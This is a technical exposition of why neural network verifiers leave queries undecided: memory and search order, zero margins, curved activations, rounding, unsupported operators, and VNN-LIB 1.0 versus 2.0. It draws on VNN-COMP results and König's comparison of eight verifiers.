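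Batch size also affected the experiment's early results. α,β-CROWN enlarged its batches automatically on one card but not on two, so the two runs did different amounts of work, and dividing the weights seemed to give a 27-fold advantage. Vorobyov and Ilyushin added a setting that forces both runs to do the same amount of work.

The default batch size in α,β-CROWN is 64. The ACAS Xu file that Alberti added in *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files* sets it to 1,000, which a comment describes as the "Number of parallel domains to compute on GPU", where a domain is a subproblem. ACAS Xu networks are small, so large batches fit easily in GPU memory. According to Ladner and colleagues, the developer of Agate, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, adjusted only the batch size for particular benchmarks, reducing it for large models.

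### Open subproblems

A batch needs memory only while the verifier is working on it, but undecided subproblems stay in memory until the verifier processes them. For each one, the verifier has to store a lower bound and the splits that created the subproblem. It usually also stores the bounds l and u for every neuron to avoid computing them again. In a network with 100,000 hidden neurons, these bounds take 0.8 MB per subproblem, so 128 GB of main memory has room for at most 160,000 open subproblems. If the verifier splits the inputs instead, it can store just the input box for each subproblem. For ACAS Xu, a box is ten numbers, or 40 bytes, so a million boxes take 40 MB.

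The number of open subproblems also depends on the search order. Best-first search takes the subproblem with the lowest bound, and depth-first search takes the newest one. In the earlier network that sums 100 copies of the two-neuron pair, proving f ≤ 280 requires 3.5 billion leaves. Best-first search lowers 19 copies in every open subproblem before it lowers a twentieth in any. At that point it has 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, open subproblems. Depth-first search finishes one branch before starting the next, so it never has more than 40 open.

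The network has 200 neurons, so l and u take 1.6 KB per subproblem, and best-first search would need about 1.9 TB. At the earlier rate of 25,000 subproblems a second, it would fill 128 GB in less than two hours. Depth-first search would avoid the memory error, but it would still take the full three days.

When a property is true, best-first and depth-first search must split the same subproblems if the choice of split depends only on the subproblem itself. Best-first search has an advantage if the run stops early. Wang and colleagues note that an interrupted search still gives a sound lower bound on the margin, which is the lowest bound among the subproblems so far. In the example, once best-first search has lowered 19 copies everywhere, it has shown that f ≤ 281. Depth-first search would still have one half of the first split waiting, with a bound of at least 299.

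Depth-first search also has fewer subproblems available to fill a batch. A verifier can compromise by taking the newest few thousand subproblems at a time, which limits the list to roughly one batch per level of the tree.

A verifier can also limit the number of open subproblems and stop with an unknown verdict when it reaches that limit. This avoids a crash, and the lower bound at that point remains valid. Despite its name, α,β-CROWN's `BabInitialMaxDomains` setting only controls how many subproblems the tool can add to the list at once before the search begins, so it doesn't limit the total number of open subproblems.

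### When more memory helps

A larger card helps if a matrix is only slightly too big. The two 17 GB matrices from the first example fit on a 48 GB card with no change to the method. But the matrix grows with the square of the layer size, so twice the memory allows layers only about 1.4 times as large. No single card could hold the 41 TB matrix for VGG-16.

Adding main memory only slightly extends a best-first search in which most subproblems stay open. The number of open subproblems doubles with each level of splits, so doubling the memory allows about one more level. Several machines could share the list of open subproblems, but this would not slow its growth.

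Several cards can also share the rows of a coefficient matrix or the subproblems in a batch. One card can usually process these in smaller groups and get the same bounds, so extra cards mainly add speed. They would help more if the slopes for a single subproblem didn't fit in one card's memory, but the verifier would then have to split the slopes across cards.

Rewriting the algorithm can reduce memory use by much larger factors, as with GPUPoly on a 16 GB card. It can also help with semidefinite relaxations, which *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as too computationally demanding for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons. The paper's method replaces the semidefinite condition on a large dense matrix with simpler conditions that guarantee it, and uses the structure of convolutions to avoid building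 the matrix. The simpler conditions are stricter than necessary, so the method can lose some precision. Even so, on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with regions defined by Euclidean distance, it improved verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

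## Why some searches end undecided with time to spare

Most searches that end in an unknown verdict run out of time or memory. Others stall well before then, for reasons that more time would not fix. The verifier may have no neuron left to split, each split may leave a smaller copy of the same problem, or the answer may depend on digits lost to rounding.

### Splits that contradict each other

Fast bound propagation can fail to settle a query even after a verifier has split every unstable neuron in a ReLU network. The network is then linear in each remaining case, so the query should be easy to settle, but Xu and colleagues give a tiny network on which bound propagation still fails.

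The network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons that both compute ReLU(x). Its output f is the first neuron's output minus the second's, so f is always 0. To prove f ≥ 0, the verifier splits both neurons and gets four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | f | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | x − x | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | x | −1 |
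| Inactive | Active | −x | −1 |

The constraints in the last two cases contradict each other except at x = 0, where f is 0. Basic bound propagation does not detect this because it does not use the inequalities from the splits (x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0) and minimises over the whole range from −1 to 1. The bound for the query is the lowest of the four bounds, −1, and there is nothing left to split.

This property has a margin of zero, which is a separate difficulty, but contradictory splits can also prevent a proof when the margin is positive. For example, the property f ≥ −0.4 has a margin of 0.4. Its root bound is −0.1 with the best slopes, and the two contradictory cases have a bound of −0.6.

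Dropping the inequalities can also loosen the bound in cases that do occur. If a network outputs ReLU(x) for inputs from −1 to 1, the active case covers inputs from 0 to 1, where the output is never negative. Without the inequality x ≥ 0, bound propagation minimises x over the full range and gets a lower bound of −1.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose solving a linear program at the leaf. Once every neuron is fixed, each split is a linear inequality on the inputs, and a linear programming solver can account for all of them. If no input satisfies them, the verifier discards the leaf. Otherwise the solver returns the exact minimum of the margin there.

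Xu and colleagues prove that the search is complete if linear programming detects every contradictory leaf. They assume that the fast bound is exact in all the other leaves, but the ReLU(x) example shows that this is not always true. The linear program therefore has to compute the minimum in those leaves too, as it does in their algorithm.

Because linear programs are slow, the algorithm waits to solve them until 12,000 subproblems are open. When a linear program closes a subproblem, the algorithm tries the parent next, and if the parent closes too, it discards every subproblem below the parent. The algorithm took 12 seconds on average on the easiest CIFAR-10 queries tested, compared with 522 seconds for an older verifier that used the same splitting rule but solved a linear program for every subproblem.

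β-CROWN's multipliers mostly make these linear programs unnecessary, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a verifier can bound thousands of subproblems in parallel this way. But gradient ascent has to find the right multiplier. When the first neuron is inactive and the second active, the verifier minimises −x + βx, which gives exactly 0 at β = 1 but −0.01 at β = 0.99. That is good enough to prove f ≥ −0.4 but not f ≥ 0.

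### A margin of exactly zero

The larger two-neuron example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has a maximum of 2, so the property f ≤ 2 holds with zero margin. Splitting neurons proves it, but splitting inputs never does, because a square of side d at the corner (1, 1) or (1, −1) always has the bound 2 + d/2, which stays above 2 however small the square becomes.

The number of open subproblems stays small here. When the verifier divides the corner square into four, it can close three of the pieces immediately, and the fourth is a new corner square. Each round takes almost no time or memory, but the splitting never ends. The best attack finds a margin of 0, which is not a counterexample, so it can't end the search either.

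The search would finish with any positive margin. The property f ≤ 2 + m has a margin of m, and the corner squares close once d is at most 2m. The full square has sides of length 2, so reaching that size takes four halvings of each side for a margin of 0.1, ten for 0.001, and twenty for one millionth. Small margins can take far more work in networks with many inputs, but the search still finishes.

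The outcome can also depend on whether the user counts a tie as a violation. Kaulen and colleagues explain that in the competition, a VNN-LIB file describes the counterexamples. A file that specifies f ≥ 2 therefore counts a tie as a violation. An attack would quickly find such an input, since f equals 2 along the whole edge of the square where x₁ = 1.

### Activations that stay curved

A tanh or a product of two variables, unlike a ReLU, stays curved however often the verifier splits it, so the search never reaches linear cases that it can settle exactly. Enough splitting still shrinks the approximation error below any positive margin, but when the margin is zero, a proof may depend on exactly where the splits fall.

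Suppose a network multiplies x by itself, x lies between −1 and 2, and the property is x² ≥ 0. On a piece from a to b that contains zero, the McCormick bounds for products allow values as low as a × b, which is −2 for the whole range. Cutting at the midpoint, 0.5, leaves a piece from −1 to 0.5 with a bound of −0.5. The next two cuts give bounds of −0.125 and −0.031. Each cut divides the error by four, but no midpoint is exactly zero, so the search does not end. A single cut at x = 0 would prove the property, because both pieces would have a bound of 0.

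Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, developed GenBaB, which chooses where to cut functions like these. Before verification, GenBaB goes through a grid of possible input ranges for each nonlinear function in the network. For each range, it looks for the cut that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides, and it stores the best cuts in a table. During the search, it looks up the closest range in the table and cuts in the middle if it finds no valid entry.

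Some values feed more than one nonlinear function. In an LSTM, a type of network for sequences, the same internal value goes into both a product and a tanh, so one cut changes the bounds on both. In such cases, GenBaB picks the cut that minimises the sum of their errors. It chooses which neuron to cut by estimating how much each candidate would improve the final bound, and it saves time by reusing linear bounds it has already computed.

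The benefit was especially large for strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 neurons that use the sine function, GenBaB raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN. The table depends on the network's functions and their ranges but not on the property being verified, so it cannot guarantee a cut at the one point that a zero-margin proof may need.

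### Deciding up to a tolerance

A verifier can guarantee an answer for smooth functions if the user accepts a slightly weaker one. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define a type of solver that takes a formula and a small positive number δ and returns one of two answers:

- "unsat" means that the formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat" means that the formula has a solution if each of its equations may be off by up to δ.

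For verification, the formula states that a counterexample exists, so "unsat" proves the property. "δ-sat" means that the margin is at most δ for some allowed input. That input may or may not be a counterexample. If the smallest margin is greater than δ, the solver must return "unsat", and if a counterexample exists, it must return "δ-sat". If the smallest margin is between zero and δ, either answer is correct.

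Gao and colleagues prove that such a solver exists for any δ above zero when every variable has a bounded range. The functions can include exponentials, sines and anything else that a computer can approximate to any desired accuracy. On a bounded region, the solver can compute a distance ε such that moving the input by less than ε changes each function by less than δ/4. It then evaluates the formula, with a small allowance for error, on a grid with spacing ε. If no grid point comes close to satisfying the formula, no point in between can satisfy it. If a grid point comes close, the solver returns "δ-sat".

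This procedure is mainly of theoretical interest, because a network with five inputs needs a grid of 10¹⁵ points at 1,000 values per input. Practical solvers discard whole boxes at a time instead. The problem is still NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions, so these solvers can time out too.

A "δ-sat" answer may be enough for the user. Gao and colleagues argue that a system that becomes unsafe under a tiny numerical change is hardly safe in practice. A user who wants a definite answer can repeat the query with a smaller δ. This eventually produces a proof if the margin is positive, but if the margin is exactly zero, the solver may return "δ-sat" every time.

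### The exponential function problem

An old question in logic is connected to whether any algorithm could give exact answers for smooth networks. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and logical terms such as "for all". He then asked whether an algorithm could still do this if the statements could also use the exponential function.

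Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that Tarski's question is equivalent to asking whether an algorithm can settle every verification query for networks that use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU. NLReLU is a less common function, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

One direction is fairly simple, because exponentials can express all these functions. For example, y is the sigmoid of x exactly when (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ. An algorithm for Tarski's problem could therefore verify any of these networks.

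The other direction starts from an algorithm that can verify the networks and shows that it would also solve Tarski's problem. It relies on an identity for x between 0 and 1:

ln x = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

A query can express an inverse such as sigmoid⁻¹(x) by requiring a number a whose sigmoid is x. With logarithms, it can also express multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. It can then express the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had already shown that an algorithm for statements with this function would be enough to solve the full problem.

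The identity needs NLReLU, so the equivalence does not extend to networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. An algorithm exists for those networks too if the answer to Tarski's question is yes, but their status remains open if it is no. Isac and colleagues leave this gap to future work and cite an earlier result that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer are decidable.

Tarski's question itself has only a conditional answer. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true for real numbers. The conjecture concerns n numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that none is a sum of rational multiples of the others. It states that these numbers and their exponentials, 2n in all, include at least n that are not related by any polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) give a new proof in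 *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, but they also assume the conjecture. D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, still treated it as unproved in November 2026.

When a verifier returns "unknown" for a smooth network, an ordinary timeout is a much more likely explanation than undecidability. Suppose the input region is a box and the margin is a continuous function. If the smallest margin is positive, splitting the region into small enough boxes will prove the property, and if it is negative, a fine enough grid will contain a counterexample. The search can run forever only if the smallest margin is exactly zero, which rarely happens by chance with trained weights.

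### Rounding errors

All the bounds so far assume exact arithmetic, but verifiers use floating-point numbers, which keep about 7 significant digits in 32-bit form and about 16 in 64-bit form. The rounding error depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1.

Rounding could even end the search for a proof of f ≤ 2. Just above 2, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so after 23 halvings of each side of the square, the bound 2 + d/2 rounds to exactly 2 and the verifier may report a proof. Although f ≤ 2 is true, the verifier could report the same proof for the false property f ≤ 1.99999999, because 1.99999999 also rounds to 2.

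To stay sound, a tool has to round its lower bounds down or otherwise allow for rounding error. GPUPoly does this with interval coefficients, and PyRAT's developers say in Kaulen and colleagues that their tool is also sound in floating-point arithmetic. Allowing for this error always makes the lower bound for a zero-margin property slightly negative, so the verdict is "unknown". The same happens with positive margins smaller than the rounding error.

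Linear programs have another source of error, because solvers accept solutions that break a constraint by a small amount. In Gurobi, a commercial solver that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use, the default tolerance is 10⁻⁶. Suppose the margin in a leaf is 1,000z and the constraint is z ≥ 0. The true minimum is 0, but the solver can return z = −10⁻⁶ and a margin of −0.001. For the same reason, it can treat a leaf as feasible when the leaf's constraints narrowly contradict each other.

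If the coefficients in a linear program differ by many orders of magnitude, the solver may stop and report numerical trouble without finding a minimum or proving that the leaf is empty. A cautious verifier then has to mark the leaf undecided, and running the same program for longer is unlikely to change the result. The verifier can sometimes recover by recomputing the bound from the solver's multipliers with careful rounding, since any valid multipliers give a sound bound. This helps only if the margin is larger than the remaining error.

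### Counterexamples that fail when replayed

Rounding can also invalidate a counterexample. If a verifier finds an input with a margin of −10⁻⁸, the same input may have a small positive margin on another machine.

At VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers checked each counterexample by running the network on the reported input in onnxruntime, a standard program for running ONNX files. They ignored the outputs the tools had reported, because some were missing and others did not match. They discovered that the same input could give different outputs on different hardware, so a violation found during verification could disappear in the check. Kaulen and colleagues write that they had not seen this in earlier competitions.

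The organisers therefore published two sets of results. One counted a counterexample only if it violated the specification exactly when replayed, while the other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. In the regular track, the results were:

| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, with tolerance | Proofs, no tolerance | Proofs, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
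| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 747 | 728 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 810 | 810 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,122 | 740 |

The tolerance moved nnenum ahead of NNV and left the other rankings unchanged. Five of the seven tools also had fewer proofs counted, probably because accepting a borderline counterexample made any proof of the same property count as wrong. SobolBox lost by far the most proofs, which is unsurprising because it does not guarantee soundness. But a sound tool could also lose points. If the smallest margin is positive but below 10⁻⁶, a proof is correct, but an input can still pass as a counterexample within the tolerance. The 2026 rules avoid this conflict by not counting such borderline violations against a proof.

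A verifier that finds a tiny violation can replay it before reporting it. If the violation disappears, the safest verdict is "unknown", since the competition can deduct 150 points for a rejected counterexample. The tool can also continue the attack to look for a clearer violation, but none exists if the smallest margin in the region is itself −10⁻⁸. More precise arithmetic can settle whether the property is false in exact arithmetic, and some tools, such as α,β-CROWN, can run in 64-bit as well as 32-bit. Even then, the counterexample may fail again on a machine that runs the network in 32-bit.

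## Unsupported layers and specifications

A verifier can also leave a query undecided because it cannot process part of the network or property. These runs often end within seconds, and extra time or memory does not help.

### From the network file to the first split

The verifier first reads the ONNX file and translates each operator into an internal form. If it cannot translate an operator, it stops with an error, even if that operator appears only once.

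A verifier may load an operator but have no rule for bounding it. The tool can still find a counterexample, because the attack only has to run the network, but it can't find a proof. When bound propagation reaches the operator, the tool either stops with an error or uses a cruder rule. For example, a function that never decreases, such as a sigmoid, is always bounded by its values at l and u, the bounds on its input. These values are constants, so they lose the relation between the neuron's input and its output. The tool prints no error when it uses a cruder rule, but the root bound is lower than it could be, and the run ends in "unknown" or a timeout.

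A verifier may be able to bound an operator but have no rule for branching on it. For example, a tool that splits only ReLU neurons has no neurons to split in a tanh network. It either returns "unknown" after computing the root bound or splits the inputs instead, which is rarely practical for images. GenBaB adds the missing branching rules to α,β-CROWN.

Bound propagation also requires knowing how many neurons each layer has. Some ONNX operators have outputs whose size depends on the input, such as a slice that keeps the first n entries when the network computes n. Agate's developer says in Ladner and colleagues that the tool could not process such operators at the time of the 2026 competition. Often the output size is fixed for a given image size, but the export software wrote it as a calculation. A user can then replace the calculation with its result.

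ONNX also has control-flow operators for conditions and loops. If a condition depends on the input, it may be true in one part of the region and false in another. The verifier would then have to follow both branches and combine their bounds.

| What the tool lacks | Typical result | Can it still find counterexamples? |
|---|---|---|
| A translation for the operator | Error while loading | No |
| A bounding rule | Error, or looser bounds without a warning | Yes, if it attacks first |
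| A branching rule | "unknown" at the root, or input splitting | Yes |
| Support for variable shapes or control flow | Error | Only if it can run the original file |

An attack can also fail without a warning. The competition's traffic-sign networks contain sign functions, which output −1 or 1. Their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so plain gradient descent has no direction to follow and runs to the end without finding a counterexample.

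Some tools return "unknown" because of limits in their design. SobolBox uses a sampling method that works for at most 21,201 inputs, so it returns "unknown" for networks with more inputs, such as VGG-16, which has 150,528. Its separate mode for benchmarks with binary inputs and outputs never reports a proof, so it leaves every true property undecided.

A tool may also switch to a method with a weaker guarantee. NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique. This method handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition has a single category for proved properties, so its tables do not show which results came from this method.

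### What VNN-LIB 1.0 could express

Properties can fail to load in a similar way. A file in the first version of VNN-LIB uses names starting with X for the network's inputs and names starting with Y for its outputs. It then lists comparisons, such as X₀ ≤ 1 and Y₀ ≤ Y₁, joined by "and" and "or".

According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), version 1.0 assumed one network with one input array and one output array, and it had no formal grammar. Developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted incompatible variants of the language. Agate's parser could not read strict inequalities, so it would reject a file with "<" but accept one with "≤". Published accounts of version 1.0 also differ. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things it could not express, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0.

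Benchmark authors often dealt with these limits by moving part of the property into the network. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the benchmark authors' descriptions of these changes.

LinearizeNN checks a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The property requires the controller's output f(x) to stay close to a linear model Ax + b, so the allowed range moves with the input x. To express this, LinearizeNN adds a skip connection, which carries the input forward to the output, and a linear layer that combines the two. The new network in effect outputs f(x) − Ax, which the property can compare with constants.

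The networks in ml4acopf predict settings for a power grid. The predictor contains only linear layers and ReLUs, but the physical constraints on the grid involve squares, sines and cosines. VNN-LIB did not support trigonometric functions, so each network includes a second part that computes how far each constraint is violated. A ReLU-only verifier might have handled the predictor alone, but it cannot process the combined network.

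NN4Sys includes learned indexes, which are networks that predict where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree, in which one network's prediction decides which network runs next. Verifiers could not easily handle this selection step, so NN4Sys uses one larger network trained to do the whole job.

The TLL Verify Bench networks naturally have several parallel paths. Many tools accept only fully connected networks, so the benchmark combines the paths into ordinary layers whose weights are mostly zeros. The largest network has 67 million parameters and only two inputs, so a tool that supports its layers may still run out of memory.

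The property in LSNC-ReLU concerns a controller for a simulated quadrotor. The quadrotor's equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, so LSNC-ReLU uses a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. LSNC-ReLU and NN4Sys both replaced part of the original system with an approximation, while LinearizeNN and TLL Verify Bench kept the original function.

### When a workaround loosens the bounds

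Even a workaround that preserves the function exactly can make it harder to verify. Max pooling, for example, outputs the largest value in a small window. A ReLU-only tool can process it if the user rewrites the maximum of x₁ and x₂ as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), but for inputs between 0 and 1 the triangle relaxation then allows outputs as high as 1.5, as in the earlier example. A tool with its own rule for max pooling bounds the output by the largest of the inputs' upper limits, which gives the true maximum of 1.

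Pooling windows usually have four inputs, which takes three of these maxima. Let m₁ be the maximum of one pair and m₂ the maximum of the other. The relaxation bounds each by 1.5, so m₁ − m₂ ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. Using the ReLU's upper line, the final maximum is at most

m₂ + (m₁ − m₂ + 1.5)/2 = (m₁ + m₂)/2 + 0.75 ≤ 2.25.

The true maximum is still 1, so a property that requires the output to be at most 2 holds with a margin of 1. But the rewritten network has a root bound of −0.25, so the tool has to split neurons to prove what a pooling rule proves at once. A real pooling layer may have thousands of windows.

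The effect of a workaround also depends on the verifier's method. Suppose a controller computes f(x) = 2x for x between −1 and 1, and the property requires f(x) to stay within 0.1 of 2x. Adding a skip connection makes the network output f(x) − 2x, which is always 0. A verifier that uses linear bounds can cancel the two terms and prove the property. With interval bounds, each term lies between −2 and 2, so the difference is only bounded between −4 and 4, which is too wide to prove the property.

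Some properties compare two runs of the same network. NN4Sys, for instance, includes monotonicity properties, which require a larger input to give a larger output. In version 1.0, the person writing such a property has to merge two copies of the network into one file. Roy and colleagues object that this stops verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies.

A single neuron shows how merging two copies of a network into one file can loosen the verifier's bounds. Let f(x) = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and compare f(x) with f(x + d), where d is between 0 and 1. The difference f(x + d) − f(x) is never negative, so the property that it is at least −0.25 holds with a margin of 0.25. In the merged file, however, the verifier bounds the two neurons separately. Its best lower line for the neuron with input x + d is (x + d)/2, and its upper line for the other is (x + 1)/2. Subtracting gives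 (d − 1)/2, which can be as low as −0.5. The lower bound on the margin before any splitting is therefore −0.25, so the verifier can't prove the property until it splits the query into subproblems.

Because ReLU never decreases, a verifier that represents the neurons as copies can show that the difference is at least 0, which proves the property without a split.

### What version 2.0 changes

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means. A query can now involve several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values in hidden layers.

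Each network gets a declaration, and the assertions can mention the variables of any of them. Leaving out the version line and the limits on the inputs, the search for a violation of monotonicity looks like this:

```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input x real [1])
  (declare-output fx real [1]))
(declare-network large
  (equal-to small)
  (declare-input z real [1])
  (declare-output fz real [1]))
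(assert (>= z[0] x[0]))
(assert (< fz[0] fx[0]))
```

The `equal-to` line means that both declarations refer to the same network file. A similar keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A verifier can use this information to share bounds, but it may ignore the information and treat the networks as unrelated.

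The new version makes some workarounds unnecessary. The LinearizeNN condition can now mention inputs and outputs together. A query for the NN4Sys tree could in principle declare every network in the tree and list one case for each choice, although a large tree would make the query very long. The grammar in Roy and colleagues has only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the squares in ml4acopf could move into the property, but the sines and cosines would have to stay in the network.

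Stricter rules also add grounds for rejecting a query. For example, an assertion cannot compare a 16-bit number with a 32-bit one. If a query's networks use different versions of the ONNX operator set, the verifier should report an error. Users must also choose between floating-point types and the type `real`, which explicitly permits verifiers to treat networks as functions on real numbers, as many do.

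A verifier can adopt version 2.0 of the standard without supporting every feature. The standard includes a command that reports a tool's capabilities, so a developer can still decline queries with several networks, for example. The VNN-LIB project collects these reports in a database, where users can search for tools that support operations such as convolutions and polynomial arithmetic. A tool that supports an operation may still not compute tight bounds for it. Daggitt's team also provides parsers, which it found to be between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers.

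In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that tools could read most of the 2.0 files and fell back to the 1.0 file when they encountered something they didn't recognize. This is harmless as long as both files describe the same property. Four benchmarks in the extended track, with 50 queries each, came only in version 2.0, so tools had no 1.0 file to fall back to.

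PyRAT's developers extended their tool to handle several inputs and networks. They entered every benchmark, as did the teams behind α,β-CROWN, n2v, SuperSimple and Vibecheck. CORA's team entered two of the four benchmarks that exist only in version 2.0, both based on the ACAS Xu networks. SobolBox reads only version 1.0. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 from 2027.

### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

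Developers can adapt their tools to the competition's benchmarks in advance, which most users cannot do. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 networks from public repositories, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. König checked 100 images per network with nine limits on the pixel change, using about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year in total.

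The main results use a limit of 0.012 per pixel and a timeout of one hour. Five tools ran on one processor core with 3 GB of memory. The other three, BaDNB, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, ran on a graphics card with 11 GB. König gave each tool only the kinds of network it was supposed to handle. The table shows how many queries each tool settled, first for MNIST and then for CIFAR-10. A dash means König did not run the tool there.

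| Tool | ReLU | ReLU with max pooling | Tanh | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 2,500 / 2,500 | 400 / 100 | 600 / 600 | 600 / 600 |
| BaBSB | 358 / 307 | – | – | – |
| Marabou | 1,001 / 400 | 5 / 0 | – | 0 / 0 |
| Neurify | 871 / 915 | – | – | – |
| nnenum | 1,754 / 76 | – | – | – |
| VeriNet | 1,799 / 841 | – | 556 / 0 | 581 / 0 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 / 2,332 | 85 / 0 | – | – |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 / 1,828 | 128 / 0 | 319 / 497 | 306 / 538 |
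| MN-BaB | 2,103 / 1,639 | 115 / 64 | 0 / 0 | 305 / 338 |

Tools often could not verify networks containing layers they nominally supported. MN-BaB should handle tanh but returned an error on tanh networks. Marabou should handle sigmoid but settled none of the 1,200 sigmoid queries. Only MN-BaB settled any queries for the one CIFAR-10 network with max pooling, averaging 0.008 seconds for each. König attributes the other tools' failures on that network to incompatibilities unrelated to pooling.

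For the ReLU networks, König sorted the unsettled queries into timeouts, memory errors and a third group of other errors. Most errors in the third group had no clear explanation. The counts for the five CPU tools were:

| Tool | MNIST: timeout | Memory | Other error | CIFAR-10: timeout | Memory | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | 1,757 | 200 | 185 | 521 | 200 | 1,472 |
| Marabou | 906 | 593 | 0 | 300 | 400 | 1,400 |
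| Neurify | 452 | 177 | 1,000 | 70 | 115 | 1,400 |
| nnenum | 0 | 746 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,400 |
| VeriNet | 697 | 4 | 0 | 59 | 200 | 1,400 |

Other errors account for 18% of the unsettled queries on MNIST, where most of the rest are timeouts, and 71% on CIFAR-10. König found that these errors were mostly undefined or related to the network's structure.

The round error counts suggest the same cause. Each network has 100 queries, so 1,400 errors would correspond to 14 networks that a tool could not process for any image, whereas timeouts usually vary from image to image. Neurify's 1,000 errors on MNIST fit this pattern, since Neurify requires image arrays with two or four dimensions and some of the networks use three.

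Most of the CIFAR-10 queries were not especially hard. The three GPU tools together settled 2,364 of the 2,500, including 2,262 with counterexamples, while the five CPU tools together settled 972. GPU tools had support problems too. BaDNB failed on 1,312 MNIST queries, which König attributes to unsupported structures or unspecified technical faults.

An error's label may not identify everything that prevents a verdict. All 746 of nnenum's failures on MNIST were memory errors. When König raised the memory limit from 3 GB to 30 GB, these errors disappeared, but the tool then timed out on roughly 650 queries.

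### Support lists in 2026

König's results describe older versions of the tools, and only α,β-CROWN and nnenum also took part in the 2026 competition. In Ladner and colleagues, developers list what their tools now support:

| Tool | Network types | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Convolutional, residual, recurrent, transformer | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, trigonometric functions, max and average pooling |
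| PyRAT | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor and others |
| nnenum | Fully connected, convolutional, some residual | ReLU |
| Bright | Fully connected, convolutional | ReLU |

Support has clearly broadened among the leading tools, since five teams entered all 30 benchmarks. But nnenum's team entered only 12, and new tools such as Bright start with the same short list of supported layers as older ones. Marabou has also improved since König's tests. With the constraints that Shmuel and Katz added, it solved most of their queries on networks with sigmoids or softmax.

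The operator lists still contain little information about how operators work in combination. König's experience with MN-BaB and Marabou suggests that it is useful to run a new network on a very small input region first. If the tool cannot settle even that query, the size of the search is unlikely to be the problem.

### Rewriting a network

A user can sometimes remove an unsupported operator without changing the function the network computes. Batch normalisation subtracts a constant μ from each value, divides by σ, multiplies by γ and adds β. All four are fixed after training, so if the preceding layer computes Wx + b, a single linear layer can replace both, with weights (γ/σ)W and constant term γ(b − μ)/σ + β. The new network has one fewer operator and no extra unstable neurons.

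Other operators can be rewritten in several ways, and the choice affects the bounds. Leaky ReLU outputs z when z is positive and, in a common variant, 0.1z when it is negative. Two equivalent versions are

- 0.1z + 0.9 ReLU(z)
- ReLU(z) − 0.1 ReLU(−z)

Leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 for negative inputs can be written as 0.1z + 0.9 ReLU(z) or as ReLU(z) − 0.1 ReLU(−z). For z between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation of the first form is as tight as any convex relaxation of leaky ReLU can be. At z = 0, it allows outputs from 0 to 0.45. The second form has two unstable neurons instead of one, and its relaxation allows outputs from −0.05 to 0.5 at the same point.

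DNNV, which König used to run the CPU tools, can do some of this work by translating an ONNX network and a property into the format that a particular verifier needs. It supports nine verifiers, but none of the three GPU tools in König's study, and it requires Python 3.7 to 3.9. König notes that DNNV's version of VeriNet lags behind the standalone tool, so some of the errors in the study might not occur without DNNV, but also found that DNNV supported a wider range of networks than the alternatives.

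Version 2.0 of CAISAR, a platform that passes specifications to verifiers, can automatically merge several networks into one ONNX file, but only for certain patterns of properties. It also builds parts of the specification into the new network. This saves the specification's author from merging the files by hand, but the verifier may still lose the relation between copies.

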